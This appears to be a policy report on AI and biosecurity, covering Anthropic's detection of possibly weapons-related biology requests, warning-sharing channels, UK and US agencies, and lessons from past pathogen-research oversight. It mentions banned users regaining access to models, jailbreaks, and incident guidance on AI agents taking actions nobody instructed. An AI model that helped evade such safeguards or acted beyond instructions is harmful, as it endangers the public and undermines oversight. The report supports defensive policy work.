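Public health bodies also need access to the models that companies restrict. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. Axios reports that the company does not make such abilities generally available in its most capable model. A government scientist working on a treatment would need the same kind of exemption as a university researcher, and would need it before an emergency because vetting takes time.

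Staff who understand both public health and AI may be the scarcest resource. UKHSA already uses AI to study drug resistance in tuberculosis, but judging how a new model could help an attacker takes different skills. An agency without people who can make that judgement has to trust the company's own account.

### British and American agencies since 2025

UKHSA has been more stable. In March 2026 the government published a pandemic strategy backed by around £1 billion for health protection, including vaccines, surveillance and testing. In October it added £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. These are national programmes rather than increases in UKHSA's own budget, and they don't show how many specialists it can employ. The business case for its planned laboratories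 at Harlow still lacked final approval in July. UKHSA's stability is also fairly recent, since it lost many posts when mass COVID-19 testing ended in 2022.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has been through much more upheaval. In March 2025 the health department announced it would cut about 2,400 CDC jobs, though it later reinstated some of the workers. The White House then proposed cutting the agency's budget roughly in half for the 2026 fiscal year, but Congress did not make a cut of that size. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist, became CDC director in the summer of 2025 and lost the job within a month.

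Separate American offices handle preparedness. The health department's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response pays companies to develop vaccines and treatments for emergencies. In August 2025 the department began winding down 22 of its mRNA vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary argued that such vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections. Many scientists disagreed, and mRNA vaccines are among the fastest to adapt to a new virus. Meanwhile, the White House pandemic office had no staff for about a year.

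UKHSA can collect hospital data in one place more easily than the CDC because it works with a national health service. The CDC depends largely on state and local health departments, which decide much of what they report and how. It could therefore take longer to recognise an unusual cluster of patients spread over three states, even if it had all its former staff.

American health officials are only weakly connected to the people who test AI models. MeriTalk's *NIST AISI Establishes New Taskforce* lists the National Institutes of Health, which mainly funds and carries out research, among the first members of the TRAINS Taskforce, but not the CDC, which investigates outbreaks. The CDC may have joined since, but a warning about a dangerous model could still reach weapons specialists before it reaches anyone who runs disease surveillance.

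### A company notices something

An AI company can notice a worrying project long before anyone falls ill. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they intended to do the work at a military research institute.

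Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that staff investigated even though the classifier had blocked the requests. They banned the associated accounts and told government authorities and the other AI companies whose models were affected. The people behind the activity regained access within days, so Anthropic had to keep looking for them.

Anthropic described four other cases, involving bird flu, venoms, toxins and the virus family that includes smallpox. Claude's help ranged from clerical work by older models to drafting a complete grant application in about an hour. The company did not name the researchers, their institutions or their countries, because identifying them could expose them to harm and it had not established that they intended to harm anyone.

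Intent is very hard to judge from a conversation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said of the May case that "what we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised". Some researchers may not know this about their own work. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

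Two former officials who reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication drew more alarming conclusions than the company, which has the underlying records and did not claim to know the researchers' purpose. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, who described the cases as involving "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Monarez, the former CDC director, saw them as real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly using AI.

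Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so officials who treated them all as weapons projects would usually have been wrong. A company acting alone can ban an account on weaker evidence than police need to question somebody.

### Whether the company may share it

Before an AI company shares a warning with outsiders, its lawyers have to consider its customers' privacy. American law restricts when online services may give the government the contents of people's messages without a court order or similar demand. It makes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, but a grant application for research that might start next year does not easily fit that exception. Courts have not settled how far these rules apply to chatbots. British data protection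 law allows organisations to share information to prevent crime, provided they share no more than necessary.

Privacy also limits the information available to share. Anthropic argues that AI companies must keep at least basic records of how people use powerful biological models, because otherwise they can't identify misuse. But a drug company with an unpatented discovery would prefer that its AI supplier keep no records.

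If several AI companies discuss a customer and then all refuse to serve them, the customer could also claim that this is a boycott that violates competition law. The companies can reduce this risk by sharing only evidence of threats and deciding separately whom to ban. Regulators could help by publishing examples of what they consider acceptable. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is well placed to do so because he also leads the law enforcement committee of the Super Intelligence Force.

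Secrecy makes it hard for both companies and governments to share warnings. A company that explains exactly how it noticed a suspicious user may help the next such user avoid detection. Intelligence officials may know that an institute belongs to a weapons programme but be unable to tell a company employee who lacks security clearance. The company could then take the institute's address in its records for that of an ordinary university and miss its most important clue.

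A scientist who lost a job or a visa because of a company's false report might sue the company. The company faces much less risk if it bans the account and tells nobody, so it currently has a legal incentive not to report.

Congress has addressed similar fears in other industries. A 2015 cybersecurity law protected companies from some lawsuits and competition claims when they shared technical signs of a cyberattack. American banks have legal protection when they report suspicious payments, and the law forbids them to tip off the customer. A comparable rule for biological misuse would probably get more companies to report. But banks send the government millions of reports a year, partly to protect themselves. If AI companies did the same with every odd biology question, the few that mattered would be hard to find, so the legal protection should cover only reports that a trained person has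 reviewed.

### Where a warning can go

Anthropic's lawyers evidently found a way to share the May findings, but the company had to decide for itself whom to tell. It has not said which authorities it told, or whether they included a health agency. Several partial channels exist for sharing such findings.

The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people who misuse those models, and capabilities that cause concern. This agreement is the closest match to the problem, but the members are AI companies, so it does not by itself bring in DNA suppliers or hospitals. A developer that hasn't joined may also never hear about a user whom members have banned.

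The US government issued guidance on AI incidents on 16 October 2026. It asks organisations to voluntarily report incidents and near misses to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (formerly CAISI) and to a centre at the National Security Agency, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The definition of an incident covers AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take. Actions directed by an adversary do not count, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The scheme therefore does not cover cases where someone asks a model for help with a weapon and gets it.

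The Super Intelligence Force may fill this gap. Its committee on reporting and response, led by the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, will develop ways for AI companies to warn the government early of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", as quoted in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. NDTV reports that the Force also named biosecurity among the risks it would address, though it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. "Other issues" could easily include a suspicious biological project. The committee should say that it does, because a company's lawyers will be more willing to approve a report that the government has clearly asked for.

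| Channel | Who receives the warning | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contact by a company | Whichever authorities the company chooses | Anyone the company doesn't think of |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member AI companies | DNA suppliers, health agencies and other developers |
| October 2026 incident guidance | CAISI and the National Security Agency | Misuse that a person directs |
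| Super Intelligence Force protocols | Still to be settled | Biology, unless "other issues" covers it |
| DNA suppliers' reports of suspicious orders | The FBI | What the customer asked an AI model |
| Justice Department task force | Prosecutors and the FBI | Worrying research that breaks no law |

RAND argues for one central point to receive such reports. A person planning an attack might try several AI models, ask several DNA suppliers for quotes and buy equipment elsewhere. Each company would see only a small, ambiguous part of this. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, spotting the pattern requires "centralized information-sharing infrastructure that no entity can provide alone".

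Companies could send such a centre a scrambled version of an account's identifying details instead of a name. If every company scrambled the details in the same way, the centre could see when two reports matched without knowing who the person was. It would ask for the name only after several serious reports had matched. This would protect the privacy of most innocent people, but the centre would fail to link reports about the same person if they had no identifying details in common.

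The centre would also have to tell companies how their reports turned out. If officials found that a flagged project was ordinary vaccine research, the company could restore the account and adjust its filters. Without that information, the company would keep reporting scientists who do similar work.

### What pooling can achieve

A simple calculation shows how much combining reports could help. All of its numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

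Suppose one user in a million is a real threat, and such a user is 20 times more likely than a harmless one to trigger a certain warning signal. The signal raises the chance that a given user is a threat from 1 in 1,000,000 to about 1 in 50,000, so a user who triggers it is still almost certainly harmless.

Suppose a second AI company and a DNA supplier each report an equally strong signal about the same person. If the three signals are independent, they multiply the odds by 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000. The odds become 1 to 125, a chance of 1 in 126.

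The table applies this to 100 million users, 100 of whom are threats. Each signal appears for 60% of the threats and 3% of everyone else, which gives the ratio of 20.

| Independent signals required | Threats flagged, out of 100 | Other people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60 | 3,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Two | 36 | 90,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Three | 22 | 2,700 | 1 in 126 |
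| Four | 13 | 81 | 1 in 7 |

Pooling cuts the list from three million people, too many to investigate, to a number that a team of investigators could work through. But 125 of every 126 people on the shorter list are innocent, and 78 of the 100 threats are missing from it because they did not set off all three signals. The centre should therefore keep investigating single signals that are strong enough, such as a clear statement that somebody wants to cause an outbreak.

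The signals are also unlikely to be fully independent. A virologist with good reasons to study a dangerous virus may raise concern at two AI companies and a DNA supplier with a single project. If, after the first signal, each of the other two is only three times as likely to appear with a threat as without one, the three together multiply the odds by 180 instead of 8,000. The chance of a threat then falls to about 1 in 5,600.

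Health agencies could remove many of these false alarms, because they know which laboratories work on which pathogens. If their specialists could clear 90% of the 2,700 innocent people without clearing any of the threats, the chance that a remaining person was a threat would rise to about 1 in 14. If they also wrongly cleared half of the threats, it would be about 1 in 26. A dangerous person can work in a respectable laboratory, so specialists shouldn't clear anyone on the basis of an employer's name alone.

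A 1 in 126 chance is enough to justify a phone call to the person's institution, or a short delay to a DNA order while the supplier asks what it is for, but not an arrest or a permanent ban from every AI service. Most of those calls will concern honest scientists, and officials will need to treat them as such if they want universities to keep cooperating.

### Who should hear what

Once the centre believes a report, police need a name and an address, and may want to keep the investigation secret while they gather evidence. A hospital laboratory needs to know what kind of pathogen to look for and roughly where, but does not need the suspect's name. If the centre writes a separate health warning from the start, doctors can prepare without the warning revealing the police investigation.

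In the test case, a company has found that its unreleased model is dangerous, so its warning is about a model instead of a person. No police force can investigate the model, and the warning will not match any report from a DNA supplier. Health agencies would still benefit from knowing, weeks ahead, that a certain kind of biological work was about to become easier. The rules of a centre that handles warnings should therefore cover dangerous models as well as suspicious users.

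A security agency, a health agency or CAISI could run the centre. A security agency could protect secrets and connect reports with other intelligence, but companies and scientists might fear that it would keep everything it received. A health agency would be more familiar to scientists but has less experience with criminal investigations. CAISI knows the models but has a small staff and frequent changes of leadership. The most sensible choice seems to be a joint team inside a security agency, with permanent health specialists and a legal limit on how long it can keep reports about people it has cleared.

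### Britain's Biothreats Radar

Britain already has a system that combines biological warnings, the Biothreats Radar, though it focuses on disease rather than AI. It draws on government data and public sources about threats to people, animals and plants. The system was still in development in 2025, but by July 2026, 14 departments and agencies were using it to follow outbreaks as they developed and decide which needed attention first. Officials tested it in Exercise Pegasus and then used it in the 2026 hantavirus outbreak.

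The Radar's use in a real outbreak is better evidence than an exercise, but the government has not described a decision that the Radar changed or sped up. The ship's passengers were also a known group with a disease that doctors had identified, so an engineered pathogen spreading through a city would be a harder test.

The Radar's supporting systems may be as important as its display. Officials have built a searchable catalogue of 49 sets of pathogen data and plan to add more than 70 others. A single service handles requests to share the data. An analyst who notices odd results in wastewater can therefore find which department holds the matching animal data without needing to know whom to call.

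None of the Radar's published inputs come from AI companies or DNA suppliers. The government's plans for the year from July 2026 include air and wastewater monitoring, automated detection and more sharing of classified data. More sharing of classified data would make it easier to add warnings about AI misuse. The Radar could simply show that a credible warning exists, what kind of pathogen it concerns and whom to contact. UKHSA could then look more closely at hospital results it might otherwise have ignored. The Radar shouldn't hold people's chatbot conversations, which most of its users have no reason to see.

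### The AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which it calls the world's first organisation devoted to AI and biosecurity. The lab will start by working to detect biological threats early and develop vaccines and treatments faster. It is part of a National AI Biosecurity Initiative that also includes the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency, the defence laboratory Dstl and the life sciences industry. The St Kitts Nevis Observer reproduces the government's description.

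The UK's planned biosecurity lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees it as part of a British habit of creating AI institutions outside existing departments. This arrangement should help the lab hire specialists and move quickly, but it also means that UKHSA, which has to respond to outbreaks, will depend on an organisation it doesn't manage.

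| Contributor | What it will provide |
|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, with trusted access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research partnerships; it will also look to provide trusted access to its models |
| Basecamp Research, a British AI and biology company | Access to its biological models and expertise |

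Up to two-thirds of the headline £300 million is therefore credits, not cash. Credits pay only for the donor's own models, at a price the donor sets, so they can't cover a virologist's salary or a sequencing machine. The lab will have a strong reason to build its work around whichever models it can use for free, even when a specialised tool would work better.

British scientists could also lose access if a company changed its terms or another government intervened, as the United States did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. During an outbreak, this could leave them without their main tools for weeks.

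Depending on its sponsors could make the lab reluctant to criticise them. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the prime minister's adviser on AI, so the government and the company already know each other well. This conflict would be serious if the lab were responsible for judging whether the companies' models were safe, but that job belongs mainly to the UK AI Security Institute, which is to receive another £120 million from the government. The lab will mostly use the models to build defences, where its interests largely match the companies'.

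The lab's gains are also hard to get any other way. Ordinary customers face filters that block some of the biological work needed to design a treatment, and no public laboratory could build a comparable model for £100 million. Company engineers can explain why a model fails at a task and sometimes fix the problem. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that no company can deal alone with threats such as new biological ones. If he is right, the companies need disease experts about as much as the lab needs their models.

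The arrangement is probably worth the risk if the government uses its own money to limit dependence on the companies. The £100 million should go first to things they can't supply, such as laboratory staff, experiments and good biological data. The lab should be able to run its most important work on at least two companies' models. It should also keep a published model on its own computers for emergencies, because no one could switch that model off, though it might be several months behind the best commercial ones. The lab's agreements with the companies should require notice before a company withdraws access, and leave the lab free to publish results that embarrass a sponsor.

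The lab's published aims do not include receiving reports about suspicious users, and an independent non-profit would be a poor place to keep them. But the lab could make such reports more useful by developing a faster way to recognise an engineered pathogen in hospital samples. UKHSA could then act on a vague warning by testing for signs of engineering, without knowing which pathogen to expect.

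## What earlier oversight of dangerous biological research shows

Few of the arrangements proposed for AI have run long enough for anyone to judge them, but the United States has regulated dangerous pathogens since 1996, and government auditors have examined the results several times. Officials have already faced problems that now arise with AI, such as organisations that check their own work and rules that apply only to people who take government money.

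### Agencies that inspected their own laboratories

The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may possess, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Congress laid the basis for it in 1996, after someone unlawfully obtained plague bacteria by mail order, and greatly expanded it after the anthrax attacks of 2001. The CDC oversees agents that threaten people, and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) oversees those that threaten animals or plants. Laboratories generally have to register before they handle a listed agent, regardless of who funds their research. The FBI screens their staff, and inspectors may arrive unannounced.

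GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) assessed the Federal Select Agent Program against five criteria for overseeing rare but serious dangers: independence, the ability to carry out reviews, technical expertise, openness and the power to enforce. It found shortcomings on all five. The programme was not fully independent because the CDC and APHIS, which run it, each own laboratories that it regulates.

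The two agencies had tried to solve this by swapping inspections. From 2012 APHIS was to lead inspections of the CDC's laboratories, and from March 2015 the CDC was to lead inspections of those owned by the Agriculture Department. APHIS nevertheless led at least three inspections of its own department's laboratories later in 2015. Its officials told GAO they had overlooked the change. The safeguard depended on staff remembering a memorandum, so it could fail without anyone acting in bad faith.

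Programme officials said the arrangement let inspectors ask CDC scientists about unfamiliar techniques. They also said that working inside an emergency-response office helped them react quickly in 2015, when the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had mistakenly shipped live anthrax to nearly 200 others over 12 years. Britain instead gave the job to an independent health and safety agency.

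GAO also heard complaints about inspectors counting vials and examining records, sometimes to check that a "Rob" on one form was the "Robert" on another. Experts said the counting did little to prevent theft. No laboratory had reported a theft since 2003, and the serious incidents in that period were accidents. But Congress had created the programme in response to terrorism, and locks are easier to inspect than scientists' working habits. AI evaluators face a similar temptation to rely on multiple-choice tests, which are easy to run.

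The agencies accepted the criticism and acted on it. GAO has closed all 11 of its recommendations as implemented. Since December 2017, a joint procedure has required each agency to lead inspections of the other's laboratories, and staff check compliance before and after every inspection. An outside review in 2019 suggested eight further steps towards independence. By 2020, officials were also using laboratories' past violations and the biological agents they held to decide which ones to scrutinize most.

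This is fairly good evidence that a flawed overseer can improve if it has legal powers, permanent staff and repeated audits. The agencies have been less willing to accept a new body above them. Since 2009 GAO has wanted a single federal body to assess the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories, including private ones. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that this had not happened by December 2025, although departments had carried out 49 of GAO's 58 recommendations on pathogen research from the previous decade.

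### Four projects in front of the reviewers

The Select Agent Program controls who holds a pathogen. In 2017, the health department (HHS) created a separate review for experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous. Agencies funded by the department had to refer any proposal "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. A group of HHS officials then weighed the risks and benefits. The group's advice did not bind the funder, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*.

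The group reviewed four projects in all, according to HHS. Two were bird flu projects that a 2014 funding pause had interrupted, and the group accepted them in 2018 with changes to reduce the risk. It received the other two in 2019 and 2024. It judged the risky parts of both unacceptable, and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), did not fund those parts.

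The reviewers did change or stop research when they saw it. The weakness was that the institute decided which proposals to send them, even though it had already found those proposals scientifically worthwhile and the review could delay or stop them. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found no standard for interpreting "reasonably anticipated", so one official might refer a proposal that another would not. The low number of referrals worried Mary Denigan-Macauley, who directs GAO's public health work. U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns for openness about such research, quotes her in *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* as saying that without a consistent definition, "we don't have assurance that they're seeing all of them".

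A low count doesn't prove that the funder hid anything, since few scientists may have wanted to do such experiments and some may have redesigned theirs to avoid the review. But HHS could not tell which explanation was right. An AI company that chooses which test results to show the government is in a similar position to the institute's, and has a stronger financial reason to withhold some of them.

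The review also applied only to research that HHS paid for, so a company could run the same experiment with its own money without the group reviewing it. By early 2023, reviewers had advised the government to clarify the wording, publish more about its decisions and include private research (Congressional Research Service, 2023).

### The policy of July 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to produce a replacement by 2 September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. They published it on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late. The delay affected scientists because the order also stopped existing work. NIH announced the suspension of 40 experiments in July 2025, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025).

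The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding research that meets two conditions. The research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, among them making a biological agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat, and recreating an extinct one. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, describes the policy as the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research.

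Research that might meet the definition goes through several hands.

| Reviewer | Task |
|---|---|
| Lead scientist | Declares in writing whether the project could be dangerous; must stop and report within 24 hours if it later appears to be |
| Committee at the scientist's institution, with at least five experts | Weighs risks and benefits with the scientist; checks the safety plan every year |
| Funding agency | Checks the declarations and looks for dangerous projects that scientists have missed; decides whether to pay |
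| Independent third-party review body | Recommends a decision, normally within 90 days; may audit up to 25% of declarations that a project is harmless each year |

The audits fix the worst fault of the 2017 review, because reviewers can now examine projects that nobody referred to them. But even at the highest rate, a false declaration has only about a one-in-four chance of being audited, so deterrence depends heavily on the penalty. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and be barred from federal life-sciences money for up to five years.

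The new body is less independent than its name suggests. The funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it alongside outside experts, and the funder still makes the final decision. However, its members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest, and it must publish a yearly account of its recommendations. It was due to be in place by 18 October 2026, with the agencies' guidance to follow by 17 November. Existing projects stay suspended until the reviewers and the guidance are in place.

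Private research remains largely outside federal oversight. Institutions that receive federal life-sciences funding must report dangerous work even when others pay for it, but those that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. Ignoring the procedures may count against them if they later apply for federal funds. The White House acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require action by Congress. Purely computational work, such as training a genome model, is also mostly exempt.

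### DNA screening that depended on grants

American officials have taken the same approach to made-to-order DNA. HHS published voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2010. In April 2024 the White House science office issued a framework that would require anyone spending federal research money to buy from suppliers that declared they screened their orders. It was to take effect in late April 2025. On 5 May 2025 Trump's order on biological research gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

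That deadline passed in early August 2025 without a new text. Suppliers and their customers still had the framework that the president had told officials to rewrite, and suppliers could not know whether new screening software would satisfy the next version. The November 2026 policy replaced the framework about 15 months late. Suppliers can no longer vouch for themselves, but the rules still do not cover buyers without federal funding.

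Bills in Congress would close that gap by regulating the suppliers directly. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo introduced one in 2023 that would have put HHS in charge, but it lapsed. Senator Tom Cotton introduced another in January 2026 that would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen, but Congress has not passed it. According to Nextgov, the company heads and scientists who wrote to Congress that June also wanted suppliers to keep records of orders, which would help investigators after an attack even if screening missed something.

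Grant conditions work well for universities, which depend on grants, but do little about buyers who pay privately, as someone planning an attack probably would. Large suppliers that screen every order because some of their customers are federally funded will catch some of these buyers. Small suppliers without federally funded customers lack this incentive to screen.

### A board whose rules would bind everyone

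In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) draw on this history to propose rules for the pathogen data used to train AI models. They sort newly created data into five levels. The lowest would hold the vast majority of biological data and carry no restrictions. As the level rises, users would have to prove who they are, get approval for their project and finally work inside a secure computer system. Scientists would send their code to that system to run on the data, and only checked results could leave. Researchers in England already study patient records this way through OpenSAFELY.

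Congress would create a Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics to write the rules. A scientist would classify a project before collecting data, ideally with a simple tool from the board, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed date. The board itself would examine the most worrying kinds of experiment. Anyone who disagreed with a decision could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind every scientist, including those in private companies.

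Bloomfield and colleagues see merits in self-regulation, which protects academic freedom and limits political involvement, but they reject relying on it alone for two reasons. First, the people who write and enforce the rules benefit when the research goes ahead. NIH, the world's largest funder of basic research, has often written the safety rules for the work it funds and left enforcement to committees at the universities doing that work. Second, the committees have had to apply vague standards to subjects their members may not know, so similar projects can get different decisions.

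The proposal keeps scientists and local committees in the process but no longer lets them write the rules or make the final decisions. That seems the right division, given what happened when one institute both funded research and decided what to refer. The proposal does not specify who would appoint the board or who could dismiss its members. Unless the law gave them fixed terms, a president could empty the board as easily as the White House pandemic office.

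The levels are also based on an uncertain scientific assumption, that a model needs data closely related to a dangerous skill in order to learn it. Bloomfield and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and point out that some models already make useful predictions about viruses from more basic data. If that becomes common, restricting the specialised data will achieve less. The rules would also not apply to existing data, which is realistic because people already have copies.

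### The case against broad rules

Many scientists object that such rules tend to spread well beyond the few experiments that justify them, and the July policy has renewed this objection. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University who has long wanted stricter control of risky pathogen research, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes it is meant to frighten scientists away from infectious-disease research in general. Both views appear in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some supporters of tighter regulation fear the wording will confuse researchers.

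虎嗅网 reports that about half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Officials also halted some antibody research that had no direct connection with making a pathogen more dangerous. Scientists in these fields have lost more than a year to a rule that supporters usually defend with examples from bird flu.

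Lists of named pathogens can also cause delays. In 2023 HHS officials told GAO that adding a new pathogen such as the COVID-19 virus to the select agent list would hinder the response to an outbreak, because hospitals and diagnostic laboratories would face extra reports and inspections. The law lets the department waive these duties for up to 60 days in an emergency. Bloomfield and colleagues avoid this problem by lifting their restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak.

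Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, defends a broad definition and welcomes case-by-case review of borderline research because no list can foresee everything that scientists will try. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) also praises the responsibility that the policy places on lead scientists. In 2026, GAO found no broad agreement on how far the riskiest experiments had directly led to vaccines or treatments, but most sources agreed that the experiments carried risks.

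A ban on a handful of extreme experiments may therefore do little harm to medical research. Most of the harm probably comes from uncertainty about which other experiments the rules cover. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 proposals are truly dangerous and that each review takes 90 days. If vague wording sends 200 proposals to review, the 195 harmless ones are delayed by a total of about 48 years. If clearer wording sends only 25, including the same five dangerous ones, the total delay to harmless research is about five years.

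The scientists' complaint seems to support precise rules and quick decisions more than it supports having no rules, and several of the people who make it want more oversight of the right experiments. Bloomfield and colleagues reached a similar view based on NIH's control of human genetic data, where committees can take months to answer a request and scientists have almost no way to appeal. Biologists blocked by AI filters have much the same complaint.

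### How far the comparison with AI holds

Officials developed their oversight methods for laboratories, where pathogens have to be physically stored. An AI model is a file that its developer can update overnight and sell to customers in many countries, so these methods suit some kinds of AI much better than others.

| Method | Large AI companies | University groups that build biological tools | Models already published |
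|---|---|---|---|
| Registering and inspecting premises | Practical, because there are few companies and they have known addresses | Possible, but heavy for a small group | Fails, because copies can be anywhere |
| Listing what the rules cover by name | Out of date within months | Could work for kinds of training data | Identifies the model but cannot recall it |
| Reviewing work before it starts | Difficult, because many abilities become clear only in testing | Practical, because the choice of data shows much of the purpose | Too late |
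| Attaching conditions to federal grants | Little effect, because customers and investors provide the money | Works for groups that depend on grants | Too late |

The select agent list had 66 entries in 2017, and the agencies have to review it at least every two years. That is a reasonable pace for anthrax, which changes little from one decade to the next, but a list of named AI models reviewed that often would miss new releases. Rules for AI have to describe what a model can do, as companies try to do with their capability thresholds. Officials could interpret those descriptions differently, which is also the problem with "reasonably anticipated". The descriptions should therefore be tied to agreed tests, so that two officials who look at the same result reach the same answer. The White House must revisit its July policy at least every four years, a pace that would be far too slow for those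 tests.

Reviewing work before it begins is also less useful for general-purpose models. A virologist who plans to make a virus spread more easily can say so in the proposal, but a company that trains a chatbot to write software and answer medical questions may discover only afterwards that it is good at troubleshooting virology experiments. Officials would do better to check such a model after training and before release, and again as people find new ways to use it. The 90 days allowed for reviewing a research proposal would be hard to fit between training and release, at least at companies' current pace.

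National rules on AI are easier to escape than national rules on laboratories. A scientist trying to avoid American rules on pathogens has to move people, equipment and samples to another country, whereas avoiding American rules on AI models may take only an internet connection. National rules still matter because several leading developers are American, and the rules can bind them wherever their customers live. However, those rules don't restrict access to a capable model that a foreign company has published.

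Other lessons, about how people behave in organisations, carry over well to AI. Independent oversight probably matters more for AI, since a company stands to lose far more from a delayed launch than NIH does from a delayed grant. It is also harder to arrange, because many of the experts on the newest models work for the companies that sell them, whereas the CDC and APHIS both had specialists who could inspect the other agency. CAISI and UK AISI could do something similar on a modest scale by checking samples of each other's evaluations. Each would then have a competent critic funded by a different government.

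Past oversight suggests that legal duties cover private laboratories better than conditions on funding do. The Select Agent Program reaches these laboratories because Congress required anyone who handles the listed agents to register. The reviews of risky experiments and the screening rules reach mainly those who take public money, and encouragement alone has not closed that gap in thirty years of American practice. AI companies mostly don't need federal grants, so a rule based on funding would miss nearly all the work that matters.

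Expert staff need time to learn the job, and changing the rules wastes what they have learned. The July 2026 policy replaced rules that the government had issued in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The 2024 version was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, the day after Trump signed the order to replace it, so universities had trained people for a system that they barely used. The Select Agent Program, which is based in statute, has run since 1996 and has had time to correct its mistakes. A law is slower to pass and amend than a policy, which is a drawback for a technology that changes every few months. Congress could reduce this drawback by setting the overseer's powers, budget and independence in law and letting that body update the tests.
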